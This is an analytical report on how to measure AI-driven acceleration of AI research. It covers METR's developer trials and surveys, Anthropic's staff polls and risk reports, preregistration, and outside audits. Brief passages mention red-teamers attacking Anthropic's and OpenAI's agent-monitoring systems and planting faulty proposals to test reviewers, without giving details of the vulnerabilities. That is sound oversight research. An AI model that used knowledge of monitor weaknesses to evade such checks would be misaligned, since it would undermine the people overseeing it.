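The slowdown result is out of date, because it concerns the AI tools of early 2025. It was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR considered the developers' misjudgment of their own speed a much more robust finding. Even a 2% slowdown would have been far from what the developers believed, and METR expected similar misjudgments in more settings than the slowdown.

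A task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of

119 / 80 ≈ 1.5.

Dividing a 4x estimate by the same factor would give about 2.7x, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same as AI improves. Someone who finishes a week's work in a day will surely notice the speedup, but may not be able to tell whether it was 3x or 5x.

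METR paid these developers $150 an hour whatever the result, so they had no obvious reason to overstate how much AI helped them, and their error was probably honest.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, but called its data very weak evidence of how large.

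The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks by hand. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

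An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has eight ordinary tasks, which each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial shows a saving of 4%.

METR thinks the bias was smaller than this, because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), used assumptions chosen to favor a high speed-up and estimated it at about 20%. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble the staff of an AI developer.

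Timing the work had also become difficult, because developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

All of these problems would presumably be worse in a trial inside Anthropic or OpenAI. METR has suggested shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everybody the same fixed tasks. It could also randomize people rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but even fewer people would want to join.

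### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The survey was more careful than most because it asked about speed and value separately. Quickly building dashboards that nobody needs, for example, increases a worker's speed much more than the value of their work.

The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. The median gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on which of three questions METR used. METR had designed two of those questions to produce roughly the same answer, but they didn't.

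METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value.

Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. This is close to the gain that the developers in the first trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The people and the question were different, so the survey respondents may have been right, but if they were wrong, they still hadn't recognized the error a year later.

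METR still thinks surveys are useful because they are cheap, easy to run inside AI companies, and able to cover matters that no experiment could. However, it warns that even perfectly consistent answers may not match reality. Surveys have generally produced higher estimates of the speedup than experiments, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is error, because most of the surveys are more recent and cover better AI.

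METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, define it carefully, and also ask managers or productivity researchers about other people's gains. These observers might judge more soberly than someone describing their own work, but a manager who has just paid for the AI has a reason to think it was worth the money.

### Sixteen people and a safety threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule out such automation. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

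METR examined the questions and other unpublished details. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one never directly answered the question. METR criticized Anthropic for counting this as a "no" and expected the company to correct the report.

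METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and rated the follow-up a minor problem. Still, Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only lower its count. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the threshold, imagining a harder one, and might have changed their answers in the other direction if Anthropic had followed up with them too.

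The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR rated this as minor too. It was more worried about the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand.

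METR also considered the sample small. To see what 15 answers can show, suppose a fraction p of comparable staff would say "yes". If Anthropic had picked 15 of them at random, the chance of hearing no "yes" at all would be (1 − p)^15. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

So the result is compatible with up to about 18% of staff saying "yes" (a one-sided 95% bound), and everyone else could have privately put the chance at 45%. This reading is generous because it uses the answers people gave after the follow-up. Before the follow-up, 5 of 16 (31%) had chosen something other than "unlikely".

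METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but its survey couldn't support it, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

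Anthropic handled the next survey better. It asked 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview and reported that one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, while four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as one had the previous time, but published them without holding one.

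### The 4x estimate

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also reported asking technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean is less affected by a few huge answers than an ordinary average is. The geometric mean of 2x and 8x, for example, is 4x, while their ordinary average is 5x.

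Besides the missing definition of productivity, Redwood Research objected that Anthropic hadn't published the question, how long people spent on their answers, or how far the company itself believed the result. The post's author guessed that the serial labor acceleration was really about 1.55x, and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. In the rough formula from the same post, 1.55x would make overall AI progress only

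2/3 × 1.55^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 1.18

times as fast, compared with 1.75 times for a true 4x. The author also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. But 1.55x isn't a measurement either, and the author described it as a low-confidence guess. An outsider therefore has to choose between a vaguely defined estimate from people who work with the model and a well-defined one from somebody who doesn't work at the company.

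Two months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median answer was also about 4x. This was almost certainly the same survey as the one in the system card, so the second 4x shouldn't count as confirmation of the first. Both figures concerned Mythos Preview, and METR describes the system card's survey as a 130-person poll on Slack.

Anthropic responded to the lack of detail by discussing the survey's method in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, which Redwood Research's author welcomed. In June, Anthropic explained that the estimate referred to extra output on the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. That should exclude the dashboards nobody would have built by hand, which are a large part of Redwood Research's concern. However, METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may have been thinking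 of all the work they do now, including those dashboards.

Anthropic also accepted that the true gain in March was probably "somewhat lower" than 4x. It acknowledged that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. But it didn't say how much lower, so readers can't tell whether it meant something like 3.5x or 1.5x.

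In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees made several claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that staff had underrated.

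### Shares, pride and fear of replacement

An AI company's staff, unlike METR's open-source developers, have reasons to prefer one answer over another, even if no manager hints at what they should say.

Owning shares is one such reason, but a respondent has little to gain by deliberately exaggerating, because one answer among 130 hardly changes the result. The shares are more likely to affect what respondents remember. Someone whose savings depend on Claude may more easily recall an afternoon when it solved a week-long problem than an afternoon it wasted.

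Pride could have a similar effect, because at a company that makes coding agents, getting little out of them may look like a lack of skill. Anonymity would help, but the form for an earlier staff survey, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, starts with a request for the respondent's name, perhaps for a good reason such as matching answers to records of how people use Claude. People who believe in AI are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, so its staff may start with higher expectations than other programmers.

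People don't always give in to these pressures. Amodei presumably gains more from a high share price than almost anyone else at Anthropic, yet in a podcast interview in February 2026 he estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. In that month's risk report, the median employee estimated a gain of 100%, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%. Amodei probably meant the speed of the whole company, which should rise less than each employee's speed. Even so, someone trying to impress investors would have cited the 100% figure instead.

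Habit can push estimates down because people stop noticing help that is always there, just as few office workers would credit a search engine for their work. Fear of being replaced may also lower estimates. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* described an August 2025 study of 132 Anthropic engineers, some of whom worried about losing their skills and their jobs.

The wish for credit matters most when a company asks its researchers who made a discovery. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the trend. If AI had caused this, the company might have been at its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause, partly because the people behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them no significant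 help. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support in public. The researchers may well have been right, since the models they had at the time were weaker, but saying that AI had helped significantly would have meant sharing the credit for some of their best work.

In the February survey, the typical employee said that AI had doubled their productivity, and Anthropic reported that nobody thought it could soon replace even an entry-level colleague. Both can easily be true, but they are also especially comfortable beliefs for people who build AI, because they imply that their product is useful and their jobs are safe for now.

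Hardly any of these effects have been measured. METR's first trial measured the total error, but only among people with no obvious stake in the answer. The closest thing to evidence about how employers affect people's estimates comes from METR's survey, in which METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff know about the first trial and correct for the error it found. But they may also overcorrect, or do work that AI helps with less.

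Neither METR nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how much company shares, pride, habit or fear change people's answers. Some related effects would be easy to test. Anthropic could send a neutral version of its survey to a random half of its staff, and a version that announces the safety threshold to the other half. It could also randomize whether people have to give their names. The effect of owning shares is harder to test, because no company will hand them out at random. Anthropic could compare employees with contractors who own none, but contractors probably do different work and know the models less well.

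## Would fixing the method in advance make a report believable?

How much a developer seems to have sped up can depend on choices analysts make partway through the analysis. In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That range includes Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling. METR disclosed the range, but a company with something to gain could have published only the end it preferred.

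Anthropic had run into the same problem in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe had been low, but called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A rule written beforehand could have specified which indicator to rely on and what to conclude from a figure so close to 2.

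Preregistration means recording a study's question, method and analysis, with a date, before anyone sees the data. The developer can then no longer choose the measure, population or cut-off after seeing which gives the most favorable result. Suppose a developer has three plausible measures of what its staff add, three definitions of "researcher" and three possible cut-offs for a "high" contribution. It can calculate 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 results and publish one. If it preregisters one combination, it has to publish that result, though it may add others if it labels them as chosen later.

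Even careful researchers with no product to sell face such choices. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers were 34% slower with AI in a plain comparison of average times. The paper on the trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), instead reported 19%, because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder. The adjustment is sensible, since it used difficulty forecasts that the programmers had made before the random assignment. But someone who wanted to report a larger slowdown could have defended 34%.

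### Drug companies and heart trials

Medicine has the most experience with studies whose sponsors want a particular answer. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies of them. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

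The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random or left out some outcomes. They did better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). The reviewers concluded that the usual checks miss whatever causes the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, starting with how it frames the question. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, because companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

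Publishing a trial's plan doesn't seem to remove the link between its funding and its results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Results favored the sponsor in 90% of trials with a full protocol available and 84% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

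The most striking evidence for preregistration comes from heart disease research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the one result that a trial mainly sets out to measure. Only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had entered their outcomes in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publication.

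Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their researchers had been free to pick an outcome at the end, almost half the trials could have reported success, not far below the 57% from before 2000. This is decent evidence that choosing the outcome late could explain much of the earlier success rate.

This still doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. All the later trials in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. For example, ordinary heart care kept improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also recorded whether a trial was registered before it was published,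 not before it began. One of the later trials was funded in 1991, years before the registry existed, so some researchers may have registered their outcomes long after their trials started.

Companies helped fund or supplied the drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, but few of the trials found a benefit. An interested party can apparently take part in a study without getting the answer it wants, at least if a public body helps to run it.

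### Promising to publish whatever happens

Preregistration doesn't stop researchers from leaving a disappointing study unpublished. A stricter version, the registered report, deals with this problem. As *Practical routes to preregistration* describes it, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

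*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Less biased publication plausibly explains much of this gap, but researchers chose which format to use and may have picked registered reports for ideas they already doubted.

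Preregistration without a promise to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. Positive results were no rarer in the preregistered group, although its samples were typically larger. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results with preregistration (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both had included registered reports. So a dated plan may do fairly little unless somebody has reviewed it and committed to publishing the result.

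The record is also weak because researchers don't always follow their plans, and readers rarely check. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared the reported outcomes with those the researchers had specified beforehand. They found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying these were new.

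All five journals had endorsed rules against this. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours, which is little work compared with running it, but no journal reader will do that for every article.

### A sample plan

A brief search found no AI developer or outside assessor that had preregistered a measurement of human contribution. The plan below, including its numbers, is therefore invented to show what a developer would have to decide.

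The design uses two of the three teams in Chan and colleagues' experiment, people with agents and agents alone, but has both carry out every project. Unlike in METR's second trial, nobody has to work without AI. The company also gets its normal result whatever the agents produce, so staff have little reason to hide their most important projects.

| Part of the plan | What the developer commits to |
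|---|---|
| Question | How many fewer projects give a usable result if people stop taking part once the project has a goal? |
| Who is a researcher | Anyone who spent at least half of the previous quarter choosing research questions, writing research code, running experiments or judging results. This includes safety researchers. The list closes on January 15, 2027. |
| Sampling | Every Monday for ten weeks from February 1, a computer randomly picks 20 of the projects that these researchers are about to start and expect to take three to ten working days. |
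| Comparison | Two separate versions of each project get the same written goal, deadline and computing budget. In one, staff use agents as usual. In the other, agents work alone, and a person may step in only to stop something dangerous. |
| Raters | Three researchers from other teams, whom an outside assessor chooses, judge whether each result is good enough to build on. The majority decides. Nobody tells them which version they are reading. They guess, and the developer publishes how often they guess right. |
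| Exclusions | Before each draw, a safety officer removes projects that are too dangerous for unsupervised agents, and the developer publishes how many. No project leaves the sample later. A version that misses its deadline, or that somebody halts, counts as unusable. |
| Sample size | 200 projects, so 400 results. |
| End date | Work stops on April 30 and rating on May 31, with no extensions. |
| High or low | The loss is the percentage of usable results with people minus the percentage without them. It is high if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 10 points, low if the whole interval is below 10, and undecided otherwise. |
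| Publication | The developer publishes the result by June 30, whatever it is. If the study stops early, it publishes what it has and the reason. |

Suppose 80% of the results are usable with people and 60% without, a loss of 20 points. Suppose also that in 25% of projects only the version with people is usable, and in 5% only the agents' version is. The margin of error for n projects is then

1.96 × √((0.25 + 0.05 − 0.20²) / n).

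With 200 projects the margin is about 7 points, so the interval runs from 13 to 27 and the human contribution counts as high. With 50 projects the margin would be about 14 points, the interval would run from 6 to 34, and the same loss would count as undecided. A developer that would rather not report "high" could get a vaguer answer by running a smaller study, so the plan has to fix the number of projects. It also has to fix the end date, because a developer that checks the results every week and may stop whenever it likes will probably stop in a week when the results suit it.

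The rule on exclusions is strict because agents probably fail most often in messy cases. If the developer dropped every run that somebody had to halt, it would discard the clearest evidence that people are needed.

The 10-point threshold is arbitrary, and another developer could justify 5 or 20, but nobody can change it after seeing the results. The raters are a bigger weakness because they work for the company and may recognize an agent's style even if the labels are well hidden. If they can guess the author correctly 90% of the time, readers should worry that this influenced their ratings as much as the quality of the work did.

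The plan also measures only part of the human contribution, because a person may have written the goal that both versions start from. To test how well people choose goals, a second study could have a research director pick ten proposals and agents pick another ten, run all twenty, and give the results to the same kind of raters. Projects of three to ten days are also too short to show what would happen to a codebase that no person had touched for a year. So even a "low" result wouldn't mean that the company could safely do without its researchers.

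### Committing to a plan without revealing it

A developer may not want its rivals to read such a plan, because a list of projects or measures can reveal what it is working on. With a cryptographic hash function, it can keep the plan secret and still prove later that the plan hasn't changed. The function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but moving a single comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that, in practice, nobody can work out the file from its fingerprint or construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

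The developer would write its plan, add a long random string, calculate the fingerprint of the two together and publish only the fingerprint, somewhere that dates it reliably and doesn't let the developer change it afterwards. After the study, the developer releases the plan and the random string, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. If part of the plan has to stay secret permanently, the developer can fingerprint that part separately and show the part only to an outside assessor.

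The random string stops rivals from working out the plan by guessing. Suppose the plan follows a public template and only the cut-off is secret. Without the string, a rival could fill in 1, 2, 3 and so on, calculate the fingerprint of each version and see which one matches.

A fingerprint proves that the plan existed on a certain date. It doesn't prove that the developer hadn't already looked at the data, so the plan should cover projects that haven't started yet, as the sample plan does. Nor does it prove that this was the only plan. A developer could publish fingerprints for eight different studies, run them all, and open only the one with the best result. If each study had a one-in-five chance of looking favorable by luck, and the chances were independent, at least one would look favorable with probability

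1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%.

Something like this happened with antidepressant trials. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of the positive trials were published but only 48% of the negative ones. If half of 100 trials had been positive, 49 positive and 24 negative trials would have been published, so two thirds of the published trials would have favored the drugs.

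The remedy is a public, numbered list of every commitment, kept by somebody other than the developer, such as a regulator. It would show each commitment's fingerprint, its date, the deadline for reporting the result, and whether the developer met that deadline. A reader who saw one favorable result and seven overdue ones would have reason to suspect that the developer was holding back unfavorable results. The list would also make Grossman's argument about silence more applicable, because outsiders would know when a developer was withholding a result.

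The list wouldn't show readers which way an unopened result points. Seven missing results might mean that the staff hardly matter, which would alarm regulators, or that the agents are worse than advertised, which would alarm investors. The list also can't include a study a developer ran without committing to anything in advance. Readers could discount any figure that isn't on the list, but this will hurt a developer only once enough of its rivals use the list.

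### What a fixed plan can't fix

AI developers replace their models every few months, so a new one may well arrive during a three-month study. The developer could keep using the old model until the end, but its report would then describe a way of working that its staff had abandoned. It would do better to preregister a rule, for example that each project uses whichever model most researchers were using on the day it started, and to report results separately for each model. These separate results would be less precise. If a new model arrived halfway through the sample plan, each model would have 100 projects, and the margin of error in the earlier example would grow from 7 to 10 points.

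A plan can also allow for changes that are impossible to foresee. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change. They added two outcomes to their own study at the end and said so. A developer loses little credibility if it announces a change, with a date and a reason, before it has seen any results.

The developer's choice of what to study is harder to deal with. As in Chan and colleagues' experiment, a company can pick the kind of task that favors the answer it wants, even if it preregisters the study. The sample plan isn't neutral either, because projects that last at most ten days probably favor the agents. Cochrane's results suggest that this kind of bias can survive all the usual checks on how researchers carry out a study. Registered reports would partly help, because reviewers can reject a question that is too convenient for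 the developer. A regulator could also give every developer the same plan, which would also make their results comparable.

Outsiders also usually can't see the raw data. In December 2026, Anthropic refused to give a committee of the British Parliament the unredacted version of METR's assessment, because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's letter to the committee, accepts that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. A preregistered plan helps a little, because readers who can't see the data would at least know which number the developer had promised to report.

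But no plan can reveal a false entry in the data. Drug trials have long had this weakness. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, studied 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor. An AI developer could do better fairly easily by letting the outside assessor make the random draw and having the raters send their judgments straight to the assessor. Neither step would require the company to publish anything about the projects.

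## What can outside observers check, and what can be kept from them?

An outside assessor can check a developer's figures against evidence that the public never sees. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most extensive independent one so far. It shows that an assessor can learn a lot about the speed-up from AI, though little of that may reach anyone else.

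### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to the end of October 2026, and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and included employee surveys. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

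METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information before publication. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected. For example, METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders see only release dates, so they don't know how long Anthropic has already been using a model to build its successor, and they may never hear of a model that Anthropic uses only internally.

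METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold rise in the growth of Anthropic's capability scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the test tasks are. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from multiple analyses, most of which fit the data about equally well.

After weighing this with the rest of the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks, where AI is easiest to grade and perhaps most useful.

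### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have risen only 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but was otherwise very unsure how much was due to AI and how much to other causes. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about this.

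The interviews help explain how people still matter. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, which would mean part of the speed-up came from adding people. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

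In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If that were a serial labor acceleration, Redwood Research's rough formula would give

2/3 × 12^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 2.9

times the overall progress. METR's central estimate of 2 would need only about 5.3x. The comparison is loose, since the employees were probably comparing themselves with having no AI, while METR's baseline period already included some AI help. METR itself gave the polls, in which people voted with emoji, very little weight. An assessor that had only interviewed staff would have had much less reason to doubt the 12x.

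### Two versions of the same report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2 with the private version of the same report, where the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speed-up could plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

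The public wording wasn't false, and the numbers differ only slightly. But Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of progress, so readers of the public version would have thought the company was more clearly below that threshold than Anthropic itself did. Only someone who saw both versions could have discovered this.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the catastrophe risk from the company's July models, though METR had doubts about the early warning threshold. After METR published its assessment, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

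### What Anthropic removed

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research say that most of the decisive evidence in the assessment was redacted. METR confirms in its opening statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions prevented everyone else from checking METR's judgment but did not weaken it, because METR had seen the evidence.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR did not endorse these reasons, and wrote that readers had to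 rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

METR's right to say that something was missing is valuable because a company can usually hide an awkward figure when outsiders don't know it exists. In this case, readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it, but not whether it would make Anthropic's staff look more or less important.

Pistillo and colleagues also say that a planned check of how much compute went to safety was dropped from the assessment's scope midway. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check, which would have covered the split between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Neither source gives Anthropic's reason. The timing makes it less likely that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but a company can often guess what an assessor will find in its own records.

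Anthropic has published figures on its own compute use that outsiders cannot check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in one week of July, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

Auditing such figures would be hard but probably possible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything it runs, with the computing time and details such as the user and the model. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could tell whether a company had halved its capabilities research, but not whether its safety work got 6% of compute or 3%.

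The developer and the assessor could make it harder to drop checks quietly by publishing the list of planned checks before work starts and explaining any later removals. This wouldn't stop a developer from withdrawing.

### From reading a report to working inside

An assessor can get several kinds of access, and each leaves the developer different ways to hide something.

| Access | What the assessor can check | What can stay hidden |
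|---|---|---|
| Reading a finished report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in it | Anything the developer left out |
| Interviewing staff | How people and AI divided a particular piece of work | What staff misremember, don't know or won't say |
| Re-rating a sample of work | Whether the developer's grades are right | Work missing from the pool |
| Working inside the company | How people make decisions, including those that leave no record | Systems the assessor can't open, and habits that change under observation |

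Reading a developer's report is the easiest outside check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers should still trust a review that the developer could have vetoed slightly less, because they might never have seen an unfavorable one.

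Careful readers can still find problems, especially if they have some extra documents. For example, when METR reviewed the February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Interviews add detail that no document contains, such as the experiments people used to skip. But employees' shares, pride and fears can bias what they tell an assessor, just as they can bias answers to a company survey. If the developer proposes the 15 names, it can also choose enthusiasts, so an assessor would do better to pick at random from the staff list.

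An assessor inside the company can run their own tests. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both exercises found faults that the companies had not reported, though neither measured how much human staff contributed.

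An assessor could measure how much human review adds by planting faulty AI proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human reviewers reject, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray feeds. Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but it knows of no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

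Suppose an assessor plants 50 faulty proposals. The company's automated review catches 30 of them, and its staff catch 15 of the remaining 20. Without people, the company would have missed 20 faults instead of 5. This test measures human contribution directly, though narrowly, and a developer can't improve the result by redefining "leads" or "researcher". It would probably overstate the staff's contribution a little, because people look harder when they suspect a test.

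### Re-rating 200 tasks

Re-rating a sample is a good middle course for a claim like Anthropic's, that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D. The assessor would draw 200 tasks at random from the company's list, look at the records for each one, ask the people who did it where necessary, and assign an automation level without seeing Claude's grade. If the assessor puts 52 tasks at AL4 or above, which is 26%, the 95% margin of error is

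1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 percentage points. So a sample of 200 could refute a claim of 26% if the true share were 10% or 45%, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 26% from 23%. Halving the margin to 3 points would take about 820 tasks.

The margin of error doesn't depend much on the length of the list. Drawing 200 tasks from 15,000 is nearly as informative as drawing 200 from 1,000.

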